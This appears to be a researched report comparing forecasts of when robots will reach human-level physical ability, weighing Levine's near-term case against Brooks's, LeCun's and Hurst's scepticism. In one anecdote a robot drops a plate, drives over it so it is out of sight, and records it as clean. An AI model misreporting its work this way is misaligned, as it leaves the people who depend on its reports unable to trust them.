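# When will robots match people at physical tasks? The forecasts and the evidence for them

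## What it means for a robot to match a person

A robot is a computer-controlled machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response. Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, points out that most industrial robots still follow a script or a human operator. For example, an arm may weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, in a space that engineers laid out around it. A home isn't laid out for a robot, and it keeps changing as people leave things on the floor, buy new pans and move the furniture. An ordinary adult can cope with these changes. Several companies are now trying to build robots that cope equally well, and experts disagree by a decade or more about when they will succeed.

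Human-level physical interaction means doing the range of everyday physical tasks that an ordinary adult can do, in unfamiliar places, about as reliably as the adult. This report compares forecasts against that standard, but hardly any of them predict exactly that. Most give a date for some part of it, so it helps to name the parts.

Navigation is getting from one place to another without colliding with things or getting lost, as when carrying a basket from the bedroom to the kitchen. Manipulation is changing the state of objects by grasping, moving, inserting or folding them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments at the AI company Anthropic, lists the steps in a manipulation task such as putting a plate on the stove: identify the right object, bring the arm into place, align the gripper, get a stable grasp, and carry and set down the object without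 losing it. An error at any step can ruin the attempt. Dexterity is fine manipulation, where success depends on fingers, force control and touch. It is needed to do up a shirt button but not to push a chair under a table.

Navigation is easier for robots than manipulation. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A moving robot also has no contact forces to manage as long as it doesn't bump into anything, and what it learns in simulation transfers more reliably to the real world.

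A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses, together with an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", into motions of its arm and gripper. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the policy's training, such as loading a make of dishwasher the robot has never handled. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, for example by steering two robot arms to fold a towel. Companies use teleoperation to record training data and sometimes to do the job itself, which is one reason to be careful with videos of robots. Rivière and Denain looked at footage of Neo, a $20,000 household robot from 1X, watering plants, and concluded that the robot did not appear to be acting on its own.

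### From camera images to movements

Many of today's leading policies are vision-language-action models. Their builders take a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further until it outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the result as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

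At time $t$, the policy $\pi$ receives an observation $o_t$ consisting of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$, and the robot's state $q_t$, such as the positions of its joints. It uses this observation to generate $A_t$, a "chunk" of the robot's next $H$ movements.

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes π0.6, a policy from their company, Physical Intelligence. The policy takes images from up to four cameras and produces a chunk of 50 movements, which covers one second. A component called the action expert generates the chunk by refining random noise, step by step, into a continuous motion. The robot carries out only the first part of the chunk, for example 20 movements, before the policy computes a new one from fresh images. In that example, the robot moves for about 0.4 seconds at a time without correcting itself.

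Choosing movements in chunks, rather than one at a time, gives small errors fewer chances to build on one another. It also gives the computer time to work. Large models run a few computations a second, according to Kadam and Parsa, while smooth control takes tens of commands a second. Most of these policies use only the current images and keep no record of what the robot did a minute ago. A related family, world-action models, also predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts.

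Training begins with demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson, who created the test, says that someone teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times and the policy learns from the recordings. General-purpose policies need far more data. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its earlier π0, by Kadam and Parsa's count, and the 2026 model LingBot-VLA used about 20,000.

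Simulation is attractive because operators' time is expensive. In *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline*, Kappel, Grislain and colleagues (2026) generate expert motions in a simulator, replay them on a real arm and record what the real cameras capture, so nobody has to steer the arm. Other teams train directly on simulated motions. NVIDIA, for example, used 780,000 of them to train GR00T N1, a policy for humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape.

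The last method, practice, addresses a weakness of the others. A policy that copies demonstrations does about as well as the demonstrations, and people find some precise tasks hard to demonstrate well. Xu and colleagues froze a large policy and attached two small networks to it. One adjusts the chunks of movement that the large policy proposes, and a penalty keeps the adjusted movements close to the original proposal. The other learns to predict which adjustments lead to success, using a human supervisor's marks of success or failure for each attempt. Within a few hours of practice, the success rate on a difficult screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%, and across four tasks the robot did the hardest part up to three times as fast. But the robot practised each task separately, so the experiment is evidence about precision and speed and doesn't show whether practice on one task helps with another.

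### Moravec's paradox

Computers mastered chess decades ago, yet fitting a screw takes this much machinery. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this contrast early. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford in the 1970s attached cameras and arms to computers, hoping that programs like those that already proved theorems and solved calculus problems could work on the physical world directly. The reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen. The robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec ranked their performance well below that of a six-month-old child and concluded that, in an absolute sense, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting".

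Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives an example. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily outline each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining cats until the 2010s.

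Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not, in absolute terms, very good at it. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

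Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, sees the same pattern in today's policies. In the interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, the podcaster Patel asked him how a robot with about one second of memory could turn a pair of shorts the right way out and then fold them. Levine answered that well-rehearsed physical skill needs little memory, much as an Olympic swimmer does not deliberate over each stroke. Keeping many things in mind matters more for tasks people find mentally taxing, and on this view a robot's builders should get the physical skill right first.

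The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it seems plausible because of which tasks researchers discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind and focus instead on tasks where people and machines differ. Narayanan also warns against relying on the paradox for reassurance that robots will improve slowly. Object recognition was a standard example of a skill machines lacked until deep learning changed that within a year or two around 2012.

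Narayanan's objection seems right for forecasting. The paradox fairly describes which problems were solved first, but it contains no timetable, and Moravec himself did not derive an accurate one from it. He expected the first "universal robots", able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, between about 2000 and 2010.

### What a forecast has to fix

A forecast date for "household robots" means little unless the forecaster defines the term. The five most important conditions to specify are the range of tasks, the success rate, the speed, the robot's familiarity with the place, and the stage of development. Metaculus, a site that pools the public's forecasts, has to include such conditions in its question on household robots so that people can sensibly answer it.

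Forecasters differ most in the range of tasks they require of the robot. Levine's median of 2030 is for a robot that runs a whole household, including cooking, shopping and washing, for six months or a year on one set of instructions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives separate dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* for getting around a home, for dexterous hands and for the physical care of elderly people.

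The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, which a video of one successful attempt doesn't show. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the success rate for warehouse picking above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged around 52% on a set of harder household challenges that included using a key.

A robot does not always need to work as fast as a person. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, which is fast enough for tidying a home while its owner is at work but too slow when something is burning in a pan.

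Most demonstrations don't show that a robot can handle unfamiliar tasks or settings. Engineers often tune a policy on the same task and setting that appear in the film, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that its performance will transfer to others unless somebody has shown it.

The date of a forecast depends on which stage of development it refers to. Brooks gives three dates for a robot that can find its way around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

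### A robot that does the laundry

Laundry shows how much the conditions matter. The figures that follow are those Rivière and Denain collected in February 2026.

If a robot only has to fold one kind of item in one place to match a person, such robots already exist. A model from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA's commercial robot has folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed quality checks.

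Clothes are harder to fold than napkins. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on jeans, and its robots can fold shirts only if someone has already buttoned them. A household load might hold twenty garments. If each fold succeeds or fails independently, a robot with a 95% success rate has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of folding all twenty without a failure, compared with 89% at the napkin robot's 99.4% rate. If the owner has to check every pile for failures, the robot doesn't save them much work.

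If robots must also work at human speed, fewer qualify. Physical Intelligence's and Figure's robots take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel. Jeans take at least ten times as long, and an inside-out T-shirt about twenty. By the reported figures, DYNA's napkin-folding robot works at roughly 60% of human speed and folds 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. Those figures imply that a person takes about a minute per napkin, but people surely fold them faster than that.

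The evidence that robots can work in a stranger's home is better for folding laundry than for most chores. In a home new to it, Physical Intelligence's π0.6 can fold 50 items it has never handled. DYNA's robots have folded in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall, and have coped with unfamiliar garments, though apparently not with unfamiliar types of garment.

These results cover only folding, but a person who does the laundry also gathers it from the bedroom floor, sorts it, runs the machine and puts the clothes away. Another Physical Intelligence policy has put clothes into laundry baskets in homes outside its training data, though it often failed on the first try. Rivière and Denain list unfamiliar appliance controls among the problems that even the best household systems haven't solved.

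The last condition is that an ordinary family can afford the robot. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could both fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. Figure's humanoid, which has folded towels, costs $130,000, and no company had put a robot into commercial use that could even fold the full range of basic clothing. No robot was close to doing all of a family's laundry in any home, as dependably as an adult and at a price the family could afford.

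The main forecasts differ in their targets at least as much as in their dates.

| Who | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, interviewed by Patel | A robot that runs a household unaided for months | 2030 (median) |
| Brooks | A robot that can get around just about any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026; expensive product no earlier than 2030; affordable product no earlier than 2035 |
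| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands, generally available | No earlier than 2030; by 2040 |
| Brooks | A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 |
| Moravec | A machine with most of the abilities of a human being | 2030–2040 |

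## The case for about 2030

Levine gives the fullest argument for the near-term view. His company makes policies for other firms' robots, so it gains if customers and investors expect robots to become useful soon. In September 2025 Patel asked him for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of his forecast for a robot housekeeper. Levine talked instead about when robots would start learning on the job, then offered "single-digit" years. Patel kept narrowing the range until Levine said, "I think five is a good median." That puts his median at 2030, but he never gave the 25th or 75th percentile. His single-digit estimate also depended on researchers working out how to combine existing ideas, which he said can be as hard as inventing new ones, and on their being "a bit lucky".

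Levine cares most about when a process he calls the flywheel begins. A policy starts with enough broad knowledge from text, images and other robots to do a modest job with people's help. Doing the job produces data that improves the policy, which can then take on a wider job. In his example, a robot starts by making coffee and ends up running the coffee shop. If the process works, companies won't have to perfect a robot housekeeper in a laboratory before selling one.

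### Common sense from pretraining

Levine did not always think robots needed pretraining, the first, broad stage of a model's training. In *Sergey Levine*, a 2026 interview in The Peterman Post, he describes filling a conference room at Google with robot arms that learned to grasp objects from scratch. They learned to pick up all sorts of things, but the skill was a poor basis for learning anything more complex. He now compares such a robot to someone assembling IKEA furniture without ever having seen furniture.

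Pretraining on web data gives a model some knowledge of everyday objects such as furniture. Levine told Patel that such a model can use a "slippery floor" sign to make a reasonable prediction about what will happen to anyone who walks there. A robot with that ability can avoid some mistakes without making them first.

Data from other robots helps too. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), Levine describes an experiment from before he co-founded the company. His group asked 33 other laboratories for their data, trained one model on all of it, and sent the model to a few of them to test. Its success rate was on average 50% higher than that of the systems the laboratories had tuned for their own tasks. The tasks were simple, such as routing a cable or putting objects in a drawer, but it is impressive that the model beat specialized systems on robots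 its makers had never used.

Sometimes a policy combines what it has learned in ways its makers didn't plan. One laundry policy pulled two shirts out of the bin at once, put one back and folded the other. Levine later said that one could trace this to a piece of the training data with some detective work. That fits his claim that a policy with enough varied experience will recombine it to suit the situation.

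Levine has described robots making mistakes that he thinks resemble a child's. He told The Peterman Post about one that was putting away utensils and couldn't open the drawer, so it put them in the oven instead. Another dropped a plate, drove over it so that the plate was out of sight, and recorded it as clean. In May 2026 he told Heater about a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, and put it away without washing it again. He counts common sense among the hardest problems left. Pretraining gives a robot useful knowledge about objects and rooms, but it doesn't yet ensure that the robot uses that knowledge when something goes wrong, which is when a robot working alone most needs it.

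Robots will also need to keep track of what they are doing for much longer. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, but Levine's robot housekeeper would have to work for months.

### Learning on the job

Levine expects people to work alongside early robots and correct them. He argues that physical work is easier to correct than a chatbot's answers, because anyone can see that a shirt is badly folded. A helper can demonstrate the right movement by teleoperating the arms, but often doesn't need to. Once his team's π0.5 model was good enough, they found they could improve it just by telling it what to do next, such as to put the cup in the sink. People can also watch a recording afterwards and write down what the robot should have been "thinking" at each point. Both methods take less work than teleoperation.

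Robots learn much more from some jobs than from others. Levine's example of a bad job is making a million welds a month on a car assembly line, because the data is unlikely to produce anything except a better welder. Robots learn most from jobs they can already do fairly well but still fail at in varied ways. Homes have plenty of variety, but a robot must be safer and more reliable before people will let it in. A workplace with trained staff is easier to enter, but a robot learns less there. Levine thinks a company can either deploy robots early and improve them slowly, or deploy them later and improve them faster.

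In May 2026 he still described his company's deployments as "experiments". One robot assembled boxes for a chocolate factory across the street, and another made coffee at the office. In a 13-hour test, a person gave the coffee robot a new instruction about every five minutes. The robot spilled grounds and wiped them up when told to clean.

In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other businesses train its models on their own data and run them over the internet. One of its partners, Actor, has a wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial job, with no operator in the machine. Another, Almond, worked with the service for four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of parts used to build that same robot. In September 2025 Levine hoped that within one or two years a robot would be competently doing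 something people actually wanted done, and he seems to have been about right.

Some striking evidence that more data makes better robots comes from the humanoid maker Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour did so in 9%. This is good evidence that the right data helps robots work in new homes. But the dataset recorded people, so the result doesn't show how much robots would learn from their own work.

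Levine thinks robot data and human video support each other. In an experiment he described to The Peterman Post, colleagues added videos of people to models that had already trained on robot data. Models trained on little robot data represented human and robot actions separately, while those trained on a lot grouped them by task. Training on robot data may therefore make it easier for models to learn from the far larger supply of human video, though the experiment examined the models' internal representations and did not measure success rates.

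For now, people do most of the work of improving robots. According to Physical Intelligence, its partners record people demonstrating a job, train a model on the recordings and try it out, then gather more data on whatever the robot got wrong. This works, but each round takes human effort. The practice method of Xu and colleagues is closer to what Levine has in mind, although their robot practised one task at a time.

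Levine told The Peterman Post that a major milestone, not yet reached, would be a robot that enters a setting it wasn't trained for, does something useful there, and improves from its own experience until it is dependable, without stalling at around 50%. The 2030 forecast assumes that a robot will soon do this in many kinds of places. If one could, the date would look quite plausible.

### Why robots might learn faster than cars did

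Patel raised self-driving cars as an objection. Google started its project in 2009, and cars without drivers took more than a decade to reach the public. Household robots might likewise give a convincing demonstration in five years and then need another ten to become a product.

Levine's first reply was that 2025 is a better year to start than 2009. Engineers in 2009 could tune a vision system until it gave a good demonstration, but it failed when they took it somewhere new. Today's systems work much better in new places. He added that this doesn't make manipulation easier than driving, and he considers it much harder in some ways.

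His other main argument is that robots can make mistakes more safely than self-driving cars can. Many parents would let a child try washing the dishes, but nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up, which finishes the job and gives the robot an example of how to recover, while a car that hits someone can't undo the harm. In 2026 he added that a robot policy needs far less hand-written software than a traditional self-driving system, and that robot builders can choose tasks, places and hardware where little can go wrong.

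This argument is persuasive for laundry and cardboard boxes but weaker for a robot that runs a household, because the robot would have to cook, and trying again can't undo a mistake with a hot pan near a toddler. Levine accepts that safety is a much bigger issue in homes.

Two of his claims are also in some tension. He told The Peterman Post about a plan from the 1990s to put magnetic sensors along highways so that cars could drive themselves without sophisticated AI. The plan failed because even if the sensors were enough 99% of the time, somebody would eventually step into the road. He expects manipulation to be similar: a robot working anywhere even slightly less structured than a factory has to be able to handle the whole problem. But if that is true, starting with narrow jobs gives a company less of a head start than he suggested in 2025. His solution is to train one general model even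 for narrow jobs, so that a warehouse robot also learns from data collected in people's kitchens. That might work, but it makes the argument depend even more on its first step.

### From the laboratory to a product

Many people doubt that impressive laboratory robots will soon become products, partly because videos are poor evidence of reliability. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that outsiders have little other evidence, since most people can try a chatbot but have no robot they can test in the same way. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, hopes for better evidence from Agility Robotics, a humanoid maker that listed its shares in November 2026 and must now report on its business every quarter.

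Levine agrees about the videos. He thinks generalization has always been the hard part of robotics, and that one can only see it over many trials. But he also thinks outsiders sometimes underestimate the technology. In the autumn of 2025, Holson published his list of household tasks he expected to be hard for robots, such as washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Levine told Heater that by December his company could do almost all of them with its existing model and a little extra data, without inventing anything new. But a robot that can do a task may not do it dependably. Levine himself says a robot might make the sandwich nine times out of ten and drop it on the floor the tenth.

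The history of language models also supports the near-term view. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2, a Google model from July 2023 that turned images and instructions into robot actions, with GPT-3, the 2020 model that first showed how general language models could be. Powerful coding agents came about five years after GPT-3. If robots took equally long after RT-2, they would reach a similar point in 2028.

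I would be wary of that arithmetic.

Levine doesn't think robotics has reached the stage where larger models are predictably better. He told The Peterman Post that researchers are still working out what to scale up, which makes the pace very hard to foresee. Early chatbots were useful despite their errors because a user could rephrase the question and try again, but a robot that needs somebody standing next to it saves hardly any work. Levine named this problem when asked why robots might not arrive within ten years. Going from 95% success to nearly 100% will take new techniques as well as better models, and he said it was "not yet a solved problem".

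A product also has to be worth its price. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time. But costs have fallen quickly, at least for research hardware. Levine told Patel that a research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, while each of his company's arms cost about $3,000 in 2025.

In 2026, Levine told The Peterman Post that the flywheel might start "now or next year" in structured jobs, and a few years later in less structured places such as homes, "but probably not like a decade". These are dates for robots to begin learning at work, so they don't repeat his 2030 forecast. If robots begin learning in homes in 2028 or 2029, they will have only a year or two to become full housekeepers by 2030. Levine hasn't withdrawn his median, but his 2026 comments fit a date in the early 2030s better.

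### What company leaders promised

Some company leaders have given much earlier dates, with less argument to support them. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that train and run many robots, said that robots would reach human level that year. They had not done so by December, if human level means doing an ordinary adult's range of tasks in unfamiliar places. Figure's 56% success rate in September was for three kinds of chores, at which an adult would succeed nearly every time.

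Elon Musk's company Tesla plans to sell its humanoid robot, Optimus. In July 2024 Musk wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoids working inside the company in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he said that Tesla would be selling them to the public by the end of 2027. Tesla has not reached the high production he hoped for in 2026. Palihapitiya reports that on October 21 Musk told investors that early production had begun on a line in Fremont, California, designed for a million robots a year. At full speed, the line would take under three days to make as many robots as all the full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, but a factory's capacity is little evidence of what its robots can do. Musk calls the hand and forearm "an incredibly difficult engineering challenge" in Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job*.

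Figure, which sells humanoid robots, is investing heavily in data. According to *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, people in 108 countries uploaded more than 16 million videos of everyday tasks to Figure's platform in four months. The company has paid them $15 million and plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the next twelve months. If data is the main thing robots lack, Figure's success rate in unfamiliar homes should rise well above 56% by late 2027.

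Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms builds industrial machines, thinks by contrast that humanoids suit small-scale tasks in places built for people, and that industry needs machines designed for a single job. Palihapitiya reports that Atoms raised $1.7 billion in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If Kalanick is right, general-purpose robots will have fewer of the structured jobs in which Levine expects them to start learning.

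Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, is more cautious than Huang or Musk, although he also sells robots. 机器之心 reports his estimate that the industry's "ChatGPT moment" is two or three years away, or five to ten if progress is poor. Counting from 2026, that means 2028 or 2029, or 2031 to 2036 in the slower case. After that breakthrough, the industry would still have to make robots dependable and affordable.

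## The case for well after 2036

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that even the more cautious robot makers are far too optimistic. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that, within decades, humanoids will do people's manual jobs just as well for less money.

Brooks has long experience building such machines. His group at MIT began work on a humanoid called Cog in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics later sold thousands of humanoids to factories. Another company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Like Levine, he also has a commercial interest in what investors believe, but he would gain if they lost faith in humanoids. His current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and he complains that investors ask why anyone would bother with them when humanoids will take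 most jobs within two years.

### What Brooks predicts

In mid-2026 Brooks restated his 2018 predictions that are still open, without changing the dates. He expects dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. He expects a robot that can get around just about any US home no earlier than 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product and 2035 as an affordable one. He now says the two product dates are "in real danger" because nobody has shown such a robot even in a laboratory. He says the "homes" in videos of humanoids are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

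A robot arriving late can't prove a "no earlier than" date wrong, so Brooks presumably means that 2030 and 2035 now look too early to him. Only 2040 is a date by which something should have happened, and he offers it as a hope. His list is therefore much more useful for ruling out early arrival than for predicting when robots will arrive.

Brooks made a blunter prediction in March 2025: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains that this covers the decade from 2026 through 2035, so it isn't an estimate of when robots will catch up. It is compatible with his older prediction if dexterous hands arrive in the late 2030s, or if the hands on sale by then are good for machines but still far worse than people's. But he doesn't define "pathetic" by a success rate or a list of tasks, so people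 would disagree about whether he had been right if a robot hand in 2035 could button a shirt nine times out of ten.

### Why touch may be harder to learn than speech or images

Brooks thinks humanoid makers are copying an approach that worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language, which all improved enormously once researchers stopped writing rules by hand and let a network learn from large amounts of data. The companies record people using their hands, train a network on the recordings, and expect it to learn dexterity. He objects that in each of the earlier successes, engineers had already worked out how to prepare the input, using what they knew about human senses or language.

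A speech recognizer usually learns from sound that software has already processed, rather than from a microphone's raw signal. The software samples the sound, perhaps 16,000 times a second, and boosts the high frequencies that help to identify consonants. It then cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures the energy in each frequency band. Much of this came from telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice listeners need so that they could fit more calls onto a wire.

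A camera delivers its pixels as a long stream of numbers, and software puts them back into a grid so that neighbouring points stay next to each other. The 2012 breakthrough came from a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in the grid, so it recognizes a cat in the corner the same way as a cat in the middle. The design goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima, who based it on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

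Language models start from writing, which people invented long ago to record and send speech. Software splits the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and English needs roughly 50,000 of them. It then converts each token into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), so that tokens with similar uses get similar lists.

Engineers have no established way to record what a hand feels and replay it to another hand, as they can with sound. They therefore don't know which parts of the sensation a learning system needs. The best-known projects use video and don't try to record touch. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts, and Figure announced in September 2025 that it would train its robots on first-person video of people. Such video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether the object has begun to slip. People depend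 heavily on that information. In one laboratory video, a woman takes four times as long to pick up and light a match once her fingertips are numb.

Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. They learn policies, which react to what the robot senses now, but he thinks people sometimes follow a plan for the whole manipulation and use touch to adjust it. If so, robots have to learn both the plans and the adjustments, and he says researchers haven't yet worked out how.

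### How well the argument holds up

A reader of the essay made a good objection in the comments: language models became fluent from text alone, though sceptics had said this was impossible because words refer to things a machine has never seen or felt. Brooks admits that this fluency surprised him. Perhaps robots could likewise learn dexterity from enough video. But the same reader pointed out that the internet held a vast supply of text, and there is no comparable supply of data on dexterity.

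The example of images is also weaker than it was in 2012. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) summarizes a talk given at Davos in January 2026 by LeCun, who developed convolutional neural networks. According to the summary, research papers now mostly use vision transformers, while vision systems that must react in real time still use convolutional networks because they need less computing. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and learns from data how they relate, so engineers build in much less of the structure that Brooks considers essential. That suggests such structure saves data and computing but isn't strictly necessary. Saving data would still matter a great deal for touch, where there is so little of it.

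Brooks's essay also cited a list of fifteen household tasks as examples of what robot hands couldn't do. The list came from Holson, who worked with him at Robust AI at the time. Physical Intelligence's robots soon managed ten of the tasks, but only after a lot of training. Understanding AI (2026), Timothy Lee's newsletter, reports that people guided a robot through 176 successful attempts, or about eight hours of data, to teach it one of the tasks, turning a sock inside out. The robots also took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

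This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. He told one reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." Robots using those approaches learned most of the tasks within months, at least well enough to succeed about half the time. His prediction about deployable dexterity holds up better, since nobody would deploy a robot that fails half the time. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list of tasks, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. As of the end of August, according to the newsletter, no one was known to have announced a solution to any of them.

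Brooks made a narrower claim in his replies to readers than in his title. One reader suggested that infrared, ultrasound and other sensors might stand in for touch. Brooks answered that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras alone, as Tesla and Figure had promised to do. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into the inner pocket of a bag and pull out the right object without looking. That seems a fair answer, but her case still shows how much of daily life a person can manage with sight and practice.

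### Useful hands and human hands

Many useful jobs, such as tidying a flat, don't require anything like a human hand. Brooks can fairly reply that the humanoid makers chose the stricter standard themselves. Figure's chief executive wants one robot that can do millions of tasks, and Musk has said that Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. To take over any manual job without changes to the workplace, a robot has to handle whatever the worker handled.

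This makes the essay a better argument against those promises than against useful robots, which Brooks expects in large numbers. He thinks that by about 2040 people will use "humanoid" for machines with wheels, with one or three arms, and with grippers or suction cups, many built for a single kind of job. Industrial robots have mostly developed this way already. The parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. No one has made a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for industrial work.

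Human-level physical interaction, meaning the ability to do an ordinary adult's everyday tasks, requires more than a useful gripper but less than the full dexterity of a human hand. Those tasks include buttoning a shirt and finding keys at the bottom of a bag, so a robot that can only fold towels falls well short. But they don't include everything a skilled assembly worker can do. A robot might therefore reach human level some years before Brooks would stop calling robot hands pathetic.

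### Acting without predicting

LeCun's main objection is about robots' intelligence, and it would apply even to a robot with perfect hands. At Davos he said that no humanoid company "has any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his reason, which is that almost none of today's systems for taking actions can predict what those actions will do.

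He wants robots to have a world model, which takes the current state of the world $s_t$ and an imagined action $a_t$ and predicts the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

A robot with a good $f$ can test sequences of actions in the model before it moves, then carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In principle this works for tasks that nobody has demonstrated, such as clearing a table the robot has never seen, whereas a policy that copies demonstrations needs relevant examples.

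Deciding what the model should predict is the hard part. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why the method behind language models doesn't carry over to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera turns towards an unseen part of a room, the model can't predict whose faces will appear, however much it has been trained. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, trains a network to describe a scene in a form that leaves out the unpredictable details, and to make its predictions in that form.

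Marc Pollefeys, a computer vision researcher at ETH Zurich who shared the stage with LeCun at Davos, argued that predicting pixels can work for narrow tasks with known starting positions. LeCun rejected this completely and said he had seen 15 years of such attempts fail on natural video. Some robot makers already agree with LeCun that robots should predict how a scene will change, since their world-action models do this. He would still object to any model that does so pixel by pixel.

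The evidence for LeCun's own method is promising but slight. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) quotes the results of V-JEPA 2, a model from his group at Meta. After training on web video and less than 62 hours of robot video, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data, picking up objects and putting them down where a picture showed. That is very little robot data, but the task is far simpler than making a bed. Figure's robots later finished more than half of their trials, which included making beds, in unfamiliar homes. That result makes it hard to believe that Figure, which LeCun's remark covers, had no idea what it was doing.

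LeCun also has a stake, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. His forecast is about intelligence in general and is vague about dates. He said that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might believe they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### More data, and more than one task

Jonathan Hurst is a more surprising sceptic, since he helped found Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids. Willamette Week (2026) reports that analysts value the company at about $2.5 billion. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Hurst considers the focus on more training data as the answer fundamentally flawed. He expects robots to start doing useful work in homes in ten years, or about 2036. Agility's robots move bins in workplaces, so he would lose little if progress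 in homes were slow. Still, his target is much easier than Brooks's, and his date is about six years later than Levine's for a robot that runs the whole household.

The same summary describes a result that complicates the optimists' argument. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it hadn't trained on, but later found a small amount of relevant training data that may explain the result. When a model has trained on so many recordings, even its developers can struggle to tell whether it has generalized to a new task or is partly reproducing examples from its training.

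But a flat rejection of more data is hard to reconcile with Figure's experiment, in which recordings of people made the robots about six times as successful. Hurst could reply that further data will bring smaller gains, and that a household needs a success rate close to 100%. Nobody has yet published results that would settle this.

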